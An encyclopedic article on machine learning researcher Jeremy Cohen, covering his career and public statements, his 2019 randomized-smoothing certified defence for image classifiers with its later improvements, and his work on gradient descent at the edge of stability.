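# Jeremy Cohen: from a machine learning PhD at Carnegie Mellon to the Flatiron Institute

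## Career, collaborators and public statements on AI

Jeremy Cohen is a machine learning researcher at the Flatiron Institute, the Simons Foundation's computational research centre in New York. Cohen studies neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots. A 2019 paper, written early in Cohen's PhD at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a way to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. A 2021 paper showed that the basic method of training neural networks usually operates under conditions where textbook theory predicts failure. Since then, Cohen has worked out equations for what happens under those conditions, chiefly with the theorist Alex Damian.

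### Training a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs more numbers. In a classifier, these are scores for a fixed list of labels, such as "dog" or "red light", and the label with the highest score is the answer. Training sets the weights, starting from random values and using a large set of examples with known labels. The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on these examples. It is high when the network gives wrong labels and close to zero when it gives the right ones with confidence.

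Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. The gradient, ∇L(w), is a list of slopes: for each weight, how fast the loss L would rise if that weight grew a little. Every step moves all the weights the opposite way:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇L(w_t)

Here w_t stands for the weights after t steps, and η (eta) is the step size, also called the learning rate.

An example with one weight shows why the step size matters. Let the loss be L(w) = w², which has slope 2w and its lowest point at zero, and start from w = 3. A step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.4, then 1.92, and on towards zero. With a step size of 1, the weight jumps back and forth between 3 and −3 forever. With 1.1, it goes to −3.6, then 4.32, and the loss grows without limit. A real network has millions or billions of weights and no such simple formula. Most of Cohen's work since 2021 concerns what happens to a real network when the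 steps are too large.

The rule above uses the whole training set for every step, which makes it full-batch gradient descent. Engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small random sample of the data instead, because that takes far less computation, and they often prefer more elaborate rules such as Adam, which adjusts the step separately for each weight. Cohen deliberately began with full-batch gradient descent, although hardly anyone uses it in practice. In a workshop talk, *The Optimization Dynamics of Adaptive Gradient Methods*, Cohen (2023) described studying full-batch training before training on random samples, and gradient descent before Adam.

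### From Park School to the Flatiron Institute

Cohen left Park School, in Baltimore, in 2012 and studied computer science at Princeton. Cohen told Park School's *Cross Currents Fall 2023 Alumni Feature Story* (2023) that a course at Princeton led to an interest in machine learning. The course dealt with getting computers to learn from millions of examples how to do tasks that people can do but can't explain, such as recognizing a dog in a picture. Cohen then worked for a few years as a software engineer at Spotify. Cohen was unsure about graduate school, but remembered hearing David Weiss, an older Park graduate who worked in machine learning, speak at a school assembly, and wrote to ask for career advice. The exchange prompted Cohen to apply for PhD programmes.

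By autumn 2023 Cohen was in the sixth year of a PhD at Carnegie Mellon, which implies a 2018 start. The advisers were Zico Kolter and Ameet Talwalkar, according to the speaker biography in *Focus Period Lund 2026*, a programme of the Swedish research network ELLIIT. The list *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University* places the thesis, *The Dynamics of Optimization in Deep Learning*, under 2024. Cohen joined the Flatiron Institute's Center for Computational Mathematics as a research fellow in August 2024, according to the Simons Foundation's page *Jeremy Cohen, Ph.D.* The conference entry for a talk on 23 July 2026, Cohen (2026), *How does gradient descent work?*, gives the speaker's first name as "Jeremiah" and still lists Flatiron as the affiliation.

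Cohen changed research subjects during the PhD, between 2019 and early 2021. The bibliography database dblp lists two papers from 2019 under *Jeremy Cohen 0001*, both about classifiers that resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. It lists none from 2020. The first paper on optimization, the process of lowering the loss, came out in early 2021, and Cohen's research papers since then have been about that process and the curvature of the loss. The thesis title mentions only the later subject.

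In his slides from 2023, 2025 and 2026, Cohen argues at some length that optimization deserves study, but he gives no reason for leaving robustness. In the 2023 talk, he says that understanding training would help people design new optimizers, choose their settings well, and know why one optimizer behaves differently from another.

### Collaborators

Kolter co-authored all three papers that mark the stages of Cohen's career, from 2019, 2021 and 2024, and Talwalkar co-authored the second and third. Cohen and Kolter wrote the 2019 defence paper with Elan Rosenfeld, another doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, whose 2024 thesis dealt with the related problem of how models perform when the data they encounter in use differ from their training data.

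Simran Kaur worked with Cohen before and after the change. In 2019 they and Zachary Lipton studied whether robust classifiers in general have gradients that look meaningful to people. Kaur was then second author of the 2021 paper on gradient descent, alongside Yuanzhi Li, Kolter and Talwalkar. In 2022 Kaur, Cohen and Lipton followed up on a question raised by the 2021 result, whether the curvature of the loss at the end of training is related to how well the network performs on new examples. Another 2022 paper, with ten co-authors, extended the 2021 finding to Adam and similar methods. In his workshop slides the following year, Cohen described the material in the slides as based in part on work at Google.

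The 2021 paper had left open why gradient descent does not diverge in the regime that Cohen and co-authors had found, and Cohen's partnership with Damian grew out of that question. Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee, who was then a professor at Princeton, found the explanation, and Cohen repeatedly credits them in his talks. By the end of 2023 Cohen and Damian were showing joint results under the heading "coming soon". These became Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, with Talwalkar, Kolter and Lee as the other authors. Cohen and Damian contributed equally and decided the order of their names by a coin flip over Zoom. Lee has since moved to Berkeley and Damian to Harvard. According to the companion website, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2025), *Understanding optimization in deep learning with central flows*, Damian will join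 MIT's departments of mathematics and of electrical engineering and computer science in autumn 2026, and prospective PhD students are invited to work on the subject there.

Cohen's newer co-authors include Rustem Islamov of the University of Basel, Michael Crawshaw of George Mason University and Robert Gower, who is also at Flatiron. All three worked with Cohen on *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026). *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* extends the 2021 finding to a wider family of training methods that measure distance between weights in other ways. Kaiqi Jiang and Yuanzhi Li worked with Cohen on a 2025 conference paper about how a network's response to training changes at the edge of stability.

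Searches for Cohen's papers can also turn up work by namesakes. The author page *Cohen, Jeremy* in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, combines Cohen's papers with one by a different Jeremy Cohen on nonnegative matrix factorization, a technique for splitting a table of data into simpler parts. dblp lists the two researchers separately, along with a third Jeremy Cohen at Imperial College London.

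### Interview and talks

Cohen's fullest remarks on AI for a general audience are in the 2023 interview with Park School. Cohen said that machine learning is in "a weird state" in which people have found methods that work but do not really know why. Most researchers pick a task and adjust a system until it does the task well, but Cohen described taking tasks that the field solved ten or fifteen years ago and asking why the solutions work. Cohen's daily work is to run careful computer experiments and check the results against mathematics, with the aim of finding mathematics that predicts what the experiments will show.

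Cohen was hopeful about the effects of AI but acknowledged being vague about them. Cohen said AI would be one of the key technologies of the coming decades, comparable to the computers of the 1960s and 1970s or to the steam engine, but that nobody really knew how it would turn out. Cohen expected both good and bad effects, and said, "I hope that the good things will outweigh the bad." The one benefit Cohen described from experience was help with programming. Cohen could have an AI system write code in an unfamiliar language, and found this "a huge productivity boost". The one worry Cohen raised was for teachers, because computers could now do pupils' assignments. They could already write essays for English class, and Cohen expected physics problems to be next.

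In talks for specialists, Cohen is more pointed and criticizes his own field. He opens the abstract for a seminar in Cambridge, Cohen (2025), *How does gradient descent work?*, by complaining that optimization theory has had little impact on the practice of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. In an earlier talk of the same name at Peking University, Cohen (2025), *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, he discussed what might be wrong. Theorists traditionally either try to prove how fast a method reaches the lowest loss from any starting point, which may never be possible for neural networks, or study the last stretch near a minimum, where training does not take place. Cohen proposed to describe how the weights move, locally, throughout training.

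In the same talk, Cohen argued that optimization theory's demand for complete mathematical rigour leads people to make assumptions that are false for real networks, because known proof techniques need them. Cohen would have the field accept work at several levels of rigour and let the right mathematics develop over time. A critic could answer that informal derivations lead a field to believe things that are false. Cohen's safeguard is that even an informal derivation should make numerical predictions about real networks, which experiments can show to be wrong.

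Practitioners tend to ask whether this research yields a better training algorithm. In his May 2026 talk in Lund, *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) replied that this is not the immediate goal, because "practical algorithm design is currently bottlenecked on understanding". Someone might put the theory to use next month, or it might take years. On his slide, Cohen calls the belief that practical gains will eventually come "faith".

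Cohen has described the ambition behind this in much the same terms for years. His biography for the Lund meeting refers to turning deep learning into "a principled engineering discipline", and in his slides from Peking he calls on applied mathematicians to help take it "from alchemy to science". He takes no position on AI risk or AI policy in these talks or in the school interview. The closest he has come is a few sentences in a paper with thirteen coauthors.

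### The case for a theory of deep learning

That paper is *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026). Its fourteen authors make its arguments jointly, and it attributes no passage to Cohen in particular. On a podcast by Imbue, an AI company that supported the work, Daniel Kunin recalled that it began when Jamie Simon brought together a group of young researchers, most of them fresh from their PhDs, for a week in the woods of the Berkshires in Massachusetts, to cook and talk about research. They had no plan to write anything. Simon recalled that most of the fourteen were there, and the argument took shape on whiteboards around the third day.

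Simon and colleagues start from the observation that the training process is open to inspection, despite deep learning's reputation as a black box. Researchers know the structure of the network, the data, the loss and the rule for updating the weights, and they can record every weight at every step. Biologists who study brains have nothing comparable. Training is still difficult to understand because these simple ingredients interact in complex ways that are hard to calculate. Physicists faced this difficulty with gases, and developed a theory that predicts pressure and temperature without following each molecule. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to predict averages in a similar way. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how weights move under the pull of the gradient.

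They see such a theory emerging in five places: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width that make the mathematics easier, simple laws found by measurement, accounts of what each training setting does, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks. Cohen's research supplies evidence for two of these. The 2021 finding is one of the measured laws, and the equations from the work with Damian are the basis for a claim that the step size in full-batch gradient descent now has a mathematical explanation.

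The scientific reason to want a theory of artificial networks is that technology has often come before the science that explains it, and that science has then explained more than the technology. Steam engines, which Cohen had also cited in 2023, prompted thermodynamics, which explains much more than engines. Aircraft helped to prompt a theory of flight that also accounts for birds, and a theory of artificial networks might likewise help us understand brains.

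The practical reason is that engineers still choose most of their methods by trial and error, and a theory could save them time and computing power. This part of the case has the best support because some of the savings already exist. Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, help developers decide how to divide their computing power between a larger model and more data. Another line of theory lets them tune settings such as the step size on a small model and then use them on a large one.

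The paper gives the least space to the safety reason. It says that some regulation of AI will probably be necessary, and that lawmakers will struggle to write rules for a technology that nobody can describe clearly. A theory that identified the variables and mechanisms that matter in a large model could help provide the clarity that oversight and control require. The paper gives one concrete route, through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. Researchers in that field commonly assume, for instance, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, or that only a few components handle a given job. A theory of training could establish when such assumptions hold.

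This is a thin argument about regulation, with no example or proposed rule. Regulators also license some medicines based on trials without knowing how the medicines work, so a theoretical description cannot be a precondition for rules. A weaker claim, that a theory might indicate how widely test results apply, is more persuasive. Trials of a medicine give regulators evidence about patients like those in the trial, and tests of an AI model similarly give them evidence about situations like those in the test.

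One objection discussed in the paper bears directly on Cohen's research. It holds that the things theorists understand today are primitive next to a large language model, so explaining such a model from first principles is surely too much to hope for. Simon and colleagues largely concede the premise and agree that building up to language models will be hard and slow. In the near term, they hope for "local theories" that explain single parts of a model and are useful without an account of the whole. Their best examples are scaling laws and the transfer of settings between models. They add that finding the right basic objects can change which practical questions people can ask, as the discovery of atoms did for the rest of science. Their examples of local theories are good, but they come from other branches of the theory. Cohen's branch has yet to produce a tool that developers rely on, and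 the answer in Lund was, in effect, to ask for patience.

Another objection is that people needn't work on a theory of deep learning if AI will understand itself before they do. The paper gives three replies. First, theory is already useful and will bring benefits in the near term. Second, AI is unlikely to solve the theory of deep learning suddenly and by itself, so breakthroughs will more probably come from human scientists working with AI. Third, anyone who cares about safety will want people to oversee AI systems, unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and those people will need a theory they can understand. The second reply is a forecast about the pace of AI, and the paper offers little support for it. The third holds even if the forecast is wrong, because people can't check a machine using an explanation that only a machine can follow.

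## Randomized smoothing: a provable defence against adversarial perturbations

By the start of 2019 researchers had proposed many ways to protect image classifiers from adversarial perturbations, and other researchers had broken most of them. The typical defence was heuristic. Its inventors trained a network and reported that the attacks they knew failed against it, and then someone devised a stronger attack. The most successful heuristic was adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial perturbations during training and teach the network to label the altered images correctly. Even with adversarial training, researchers could report only that a particular attack had failed to make the network mislabel a given image.

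Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the network's answer, but they had not scaled to large networks. Exact methods, which determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, had only handled networks with up to about 100,000 activations (the internal values a network computes for each input). Approximate methods, which need less computation, had not worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

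Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the difficulty by not analysing the inside of the network. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common answer. They credit their predecessors for the idea. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed it as a certified defence, with a proof based on differential privacy (the mathematics of hiding individuals in published statistics), and had used it to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. Bai Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee with tools from information theory. Both guarantees were loose, meaning that the classifier was always more robust than the proof could show. Cohen and colleagues named the technique "randomized smoothing" and found the exact guarantee.

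### The certified radius

Call the original network f, the base classifier, and let x be an image, written as a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise ε is a list of the same length, whose entries are independent random draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma). The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

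The theorem measures the size of a perturbation by its ℓ2 norm: square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. Suppose that f gives the winning label to noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g returns the same label for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This R is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The radius grows with the noise level and with the lead of the winning label. The formula holds for any classifier f, including networks of any size or design and classifiers that aren't networks.

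With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and f gives the winning label to 90% of noisy copies, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. With the same inputs, Lecuyer and colleagues' formula gives a certified radius of about 0.20, and Li and colleagues' gives a radius between the two.

### Why the radius holds

The proof for two labels assumes only that f gives label A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of the original image, and it considers the worst case among all such f. If an attacker shifts the image by a perturbation δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too. The smoothed classifier still answers A as long as f gives label A to more than half of the shifted cloud.

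In the example, f may therefore mislabel 10% of the original cloud, and the worst f is the one whose errors cover as much of the shifted cloud as possible. Points far along the direction of δ are much more common in the shifted cloud than in the original, and this ratio rises steadily with distance in that direction. The errors of the worst f therefore all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which makes it a linear classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful way to tell two probability distributions apart.

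Once the worst case is linear, the rest is one-dimensional. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and after a shift of length ‖δ‖ the share of the cloud on the correct side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The guaranteed share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 cuts it from 90% to about 75%, and one of length 0.64 cuts it to 50%.

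The same linear classifier shows that the guarantee is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier that fits the known probabilities but whose smoothed version changes its prediction, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. A particular smoothed classifier can still be robust beyond R. Cohen and colleagues construct an artificial f whose smoothed prediction never changes, even though the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who knew more about f could certify a larger radius, but nobody knew how to obtain and use that knowledge for large networks.

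### Certifying by sampling

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY. It runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and takes the most common label as its guess for the most probable label. It then runs the network on 100,000 fresh copies, counts how often that label comes up, and computes a lower bound on p_A that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. It uses one minus this bound for p_B. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the bound, and otherwise it abstains.

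Estimating p_A from samples usually reduces the certified radius only slightly. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound is about 0.897, and the radius in the example drops from 0.64 to 0.63. The reduction is severe when the network is nearly always right. Even if all n copies get the same label, the best available lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted failure rate. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, that bound is 0.99993, and the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ. Taking more samples raises this limit very slowly. Reaching 4σ would take about 220,000 copies, and reaching 5σ about 24 million.

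The base classifier also needs to be trained on noisy images, because a network trained on clean photographs often mislabels copies with heavy noise, which leaves little to certify. Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer's group and added noise of the same level σ to the training images.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For ImageNet they used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and certified 500 test images, taking 110 seconds per image. Unlike ordinary accuracy, which doesn't account for perturbations, certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius.

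| Radius | Best noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The summary table at the front of the paper lists σ = 0.50 for radius 2.0. This must be an error, because sampling can certify a radius of at most 1.9 at σ = 0.50. The appendix results also show that certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is 0% for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00.

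Random guessing would get 0.1% of ImageNet right, so a provable accuracy of 49% was a real achievement, though still too low to rely on. The radii are also modest. A perturbation of size 1.0 could change a single pixel value across its whole range of 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. Larger radii require more noise, which hides the subject of the photograph, so ordinary accuracy falls from 67% to 44% down the table.

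Other certified defences worked on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, so Cohen and colleagues could compare smoothing with them. The strongest was a 2018 method by Eric Wong, Kolter and colleagues. Smoothing with a 110-layer network outperformed it at every radius. Part of that advantage came from the larger network, but smoothing still did better at all but the smallest radii when it used the same small network as Wong's method. Cohen and colleagues attributed this to the training in Wong's method, which constrained the network so heavily that many of its weights became zero. The comparison slightly favours smoothing, because each smoothing certificate carries a 0.1% risk of error, while Wong's certificates are certain.

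### Perceptually-aligned gradients

In October 2019, Cohen returned to smoothed classifiers before changing subject. Other researchers had noticed that if one repeatedly adjusts an image to raise an adversarially trained network's score for, say, "terrier", the image starts to look like a terrier. With an ordinary network, the same procedure only adds grain. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) asked whether the recognisable changes were specific to adversarial training or occurred with robust classifiers in general.

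They took a smoothed ResNet-50 trained without adversarial training and changed photographs in 300 small steps towards a chosen category, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. Features of the target category appeared in the photographs. At high noise levels the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, while at low levels it scattered parts of the object around the picture. Starting from random blurs, it produced recognizable but muddled images, including a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes.

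Two quite different routes to robustness had the same side effect, which supports the view that robustness itself is responsible. However, the evidence is a set of pictures that readers judge by eye, and Kaur and colleagues offered no explanation. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju proposed one in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), which credits Kaur and colleagues with coining the term. Realistic images form a thin sheet within the space of all pixel grids. If a classifier's scores change less when an image moves off the sheet than when it moves along it, the classifier's gradient must point mostly along the sheet, towards other realistic images. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two properties are equivalent for very small noise, and found in experiments that they occur together in robust networks, including smoothed ones.

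### Progress since 2019

Because the guarantee holds for any base classifier, later researchers could raise certified accuracy without changing the proof. Within months, Salman, Yang and colleagues did so by combining smoothing with adversarial training in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They searched for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier, rather than the base classifier alone, and trained on noisy copies of the perturbed images. With the same ResNet-50 architecture and certification procedure, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0.

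A larger change was to remove the noise before classifying. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues showed that an ordinary classifier with a denoiser in front of it can serve as the base classifier. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they denoise very well, and a single step was enough.

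A denoiser that misjudges the noise hands the classifier a subtly wrong picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that causes the most misleading pictures and trained the classifier on those. Their ImageNet results are among the best so far:

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
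|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini's method, with the classifier retrained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from 100 test images, so each figure has a standard error of four or five points, and the lead over Carlini's method is less certain than the improvement since 2019. Much of that improvement comes from larger models, and the diffusion model alone has 552 million weights.

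The 2019 method is also limited by using one noise level for every image, although some images tolerate far more noise than others. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level and a second to label the image. The proof still works if the chosen level is constant around the image, which the first classifier's certificate establishes. On ImageNet, they report gains over earlier work of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation.

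The main alternative to smoothing is to build a network whose output provably cannot change faster than its input. This gives certainty rather than smoothing's 99.9% confidence, and needs no sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks up to two billion weights and certified 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1, a record for the approach. Smoothing reached 37% at that radius in 2019 with a far smaller network, so it still certifies many more images for anyone who can accept a small risk of error.

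### Objections and replies

The most practical complaint is that a certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network, while an ordinary prediction takes one. Cohen and colleagues replied in 2019 that users who only want the smoothed answer, without a radius, can use 100 runs. That took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and gave 65% accuracy, with no answer for 12% of images. However, an attacker could increase the share of unanswered images by altering images slightly so that the vote is nearly tied.

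Diffusion models then made certification even slower. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) measured 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with an elaborate diffusion-based method. They trained a single network to both denoise and classify images, which took 85 times less computation on average than Carlini's approach and certified more images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through an approximation of the network, making certification nearly ten times faster than with standard smoothing.

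The objection that the certificates cover the wrong attacks is harder to answer. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models*, describe a stop sign that fools a network because of a few stickers, which any driver would ignore. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by half its range has an ℓ2 size of about 17, far beyond any radius in the tables above. *Position* (2025) states in its full title that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, though it rates Cohen's type of certificate as the best-performing form of smoothing. The reply is that a certificate permanently settles one precisely defined question, and that certificates based on other kinds of noise can settle others. Uniform noise, for example, gives good certificates when one measures a perturbation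 by the sum of its changes.

That reply fails for the ℓ∞ norm, an important measure that records the largest change to any single pixel value. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Changing every value by one level out of 255 is invisible, but the ℓ2 size of the change is already 1.5. Even a certificate of radius 3 therefore protects against changes of only about two levels per value. Better noise cannot help much, because Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of values.

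For images, higher resolution helps somewhat. Cohen and colleagues showed that doubling an image's height and width allows the certified ℓ2 radius to double, because one can double the noise and still recover the original smoothed classifier by averaging each block of four pixels. The ℓ∞ protection then stays at a couple of shades per pixel as resolution grows, instead of shrinking.

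## The edge of stability: how gradient descent behaves in practice

According to textbook theory, gradient descent fails if the step size is too large for the curvature of the loss. In 2021, Cohen and his co-authors measured that curvature throughout full-batch training.

### Sharpness and the 2/η threshold

Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. With a single weight, it is the second derivative of the loss. With many weights, it depends on the direction in which they move. The Hessian, a square table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight, gives the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, S.

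The simplest case is a bowl-shaped loss with one weight, L(w) = ½Sw². It has slope Sw, curvature S and its lowest point at zero. One step of gradient descent gives

w_{t+1} = w_t − ηSw_t = (1 − ηS)w_t

Each step therefore multiplies the error, the distance from the lowest point, by 1 − ηS. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which means S < 2/η when the curvature is positive.

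With a step size of 0.1, the threshold is 20. If S is 19, the factor is −0.9. The weight overshoots the lowest point each time but lands closer to it, and after 50 steps the error is about 0.5% of its starting size. If S is 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is about 117 times its starting size.

With many weights, the same thing happens separately along each eigenvector. Suppose the curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in another, and the step size is 0.11. Each step multiplies the error by 0.89 in the gentle direction, so it shrinks, and by −1.2 in the steep direction, so it grows. One steep direction is enough to make gradient descent diverge, so the limit depends on the sharpness, not the average curvature.

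Near any given setting of the weights, a quadratic function approximates a neural network's loss well, even though the loss isn't bowl-shaped overall. Textbooks therefore advise keeping the step size below 2 divided by the sharpness.

### The 2021 experiments

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) first trained a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. They used a step size of 2/600, small enough that the sharpness never reached the threshold of 600. With a squared-error loss, the sharpness rose throughout training, apart from a brief dip at the start. They named this tendency progressive sharpening.

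They then trained the same network with a step size of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Once the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction, and the swings grew, as they do in a bowl. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, but after about 215 steps the loss spiked. It then came down and continued to fall, with frequent small rises, instead of growing as it would in a bowl, because large swings reduce the sharpness. For the rest of training, the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, a state called the edge of stability.

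Cohen and colleagues tested whether the sharpness had levelled off because of the step size or because the network had finished sharpening. They trained with a step size of 2/200 for 6,000 steps and then cut it to 2/300, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to climb and stopped at the new threshold, which showed that the step size had been limiting it.

The result held for eleven networks trained on the 5,000 images, with both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Some of the networks were fully connected and others were convolutional (designed for images), and their activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside a network, varied. The result also held for a Transformer (the design behind modern language models) trained on Wikipedia text, and for three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10.

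Cohen and colleagues trained one of these standard networks, a VGG, with a close approximation to infinitely small steps, and its sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2227.6. To stay stable throughout, gradient descent would need a step size below 2/2227.6, or about 0.0009, and they calculated that training would then take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it took 329. The steps were 178 times larger but training was only about 50 times shorter, so the larger steps achieved less for their size. Still, the stable step size would be too slow to be practical for this network, and the same was true of the other two.

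However, the sharpness may rise only a little if the network is shallow or very wide, or if the task is easy. In those cases, a stable step size can be reasonable. With cross-entropy, the sharpness often drops near the end of training because this loss flattens out once the network confidently predicts the right labels.

Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening occurs. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three kinds of small network with ten optimizers, mostly variants of gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. After they corrected for a constant factor by which each optimizer scales its steps, the sharpness followed almost the same curve under all ten until it neared the edge of stability. The curve differed between networks. The cause of sharpening therefore seems to lie in the network and its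 task, while the optimizer only determines where sharpening stops.

Lee and Lee also stress that sharpening does not always happen. They found that the sharpness fell at very small step sizes. But every run lasted 200,000 steps, which at those step sizes covers only the beginning of training, where the 2021 experiments had also shown a dip. At very large step sizes, the sharpness can start above the threshold, which leaves it no room to rise.

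### Conflict with optimization theory

Many proofs that gradient descent works rely on the guarantee that a step lowers the loss if the sharpness stays below 2/η along the way. At the edge of stability, the sharpness is slightly above 2/η for most of training, so these proofs do not apply. Some analyses of neural networks also conclude that the loss falls at every step, which is false at any practical step size. The theorems are still correct, but real training does not meet their conditions.

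The quadratic approximation fails too. It correctly predicts that the swings will start, but wrongly predicts that training will then diverge. A theory of training at the edge therefore needs more than slope and curvature.

A traditional rule for choosing the step size also did badly. It sets the step size to 1/S, half the stability limit, so the step size shrinks as the sharpness grows. Cohen and colleagues compared this rule with a step size fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness. The fixed step size often made the loss go up, but it trained the network considerably faster.

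Other researchers had seen parts of this before. In 2018 Lei Wu and colleagues reported that the sharpness at the end of full-batch training was close to 2/η, although theory only required it to be below that value. That year, Chen Xing and colleagues also described gradient descent bouncing between the walls of a valley. In 2020 Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues, who studied training on small random batches, conjectured that sharpness rises until training becomes unstable. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to predicting the edge of stability for full-batch gradient descent. But Jastrzębski's group ran no full-batch experiments, and the pattern is much harder to see with small batches. The 2021 paper's contribution was to isolate the case in which the rule is exact and show how widely it holds.

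### Adam

Adam moves along a running average of recent gradients and divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. The relevant curvature is therefore given by the preconditioned Hessian, the Hessian rescaled by those divisors. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found that in full-batch training, the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, called the preconditioned sharpness, rises to a threshold and stays there. They found the same with seven other adaptive methods and variants of Adam.

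With Adam's usual momentum setting, β₁ = 0.9, the running average raises the threshold from 2/η to 38/η. When a weight swings back and forth, its gradient changes sign at every step, so the gradients mostly cancel in the average. What remains is (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or 1/19, of the latest gradient. The curvature can therefore be 19 times higher before the swings grow.

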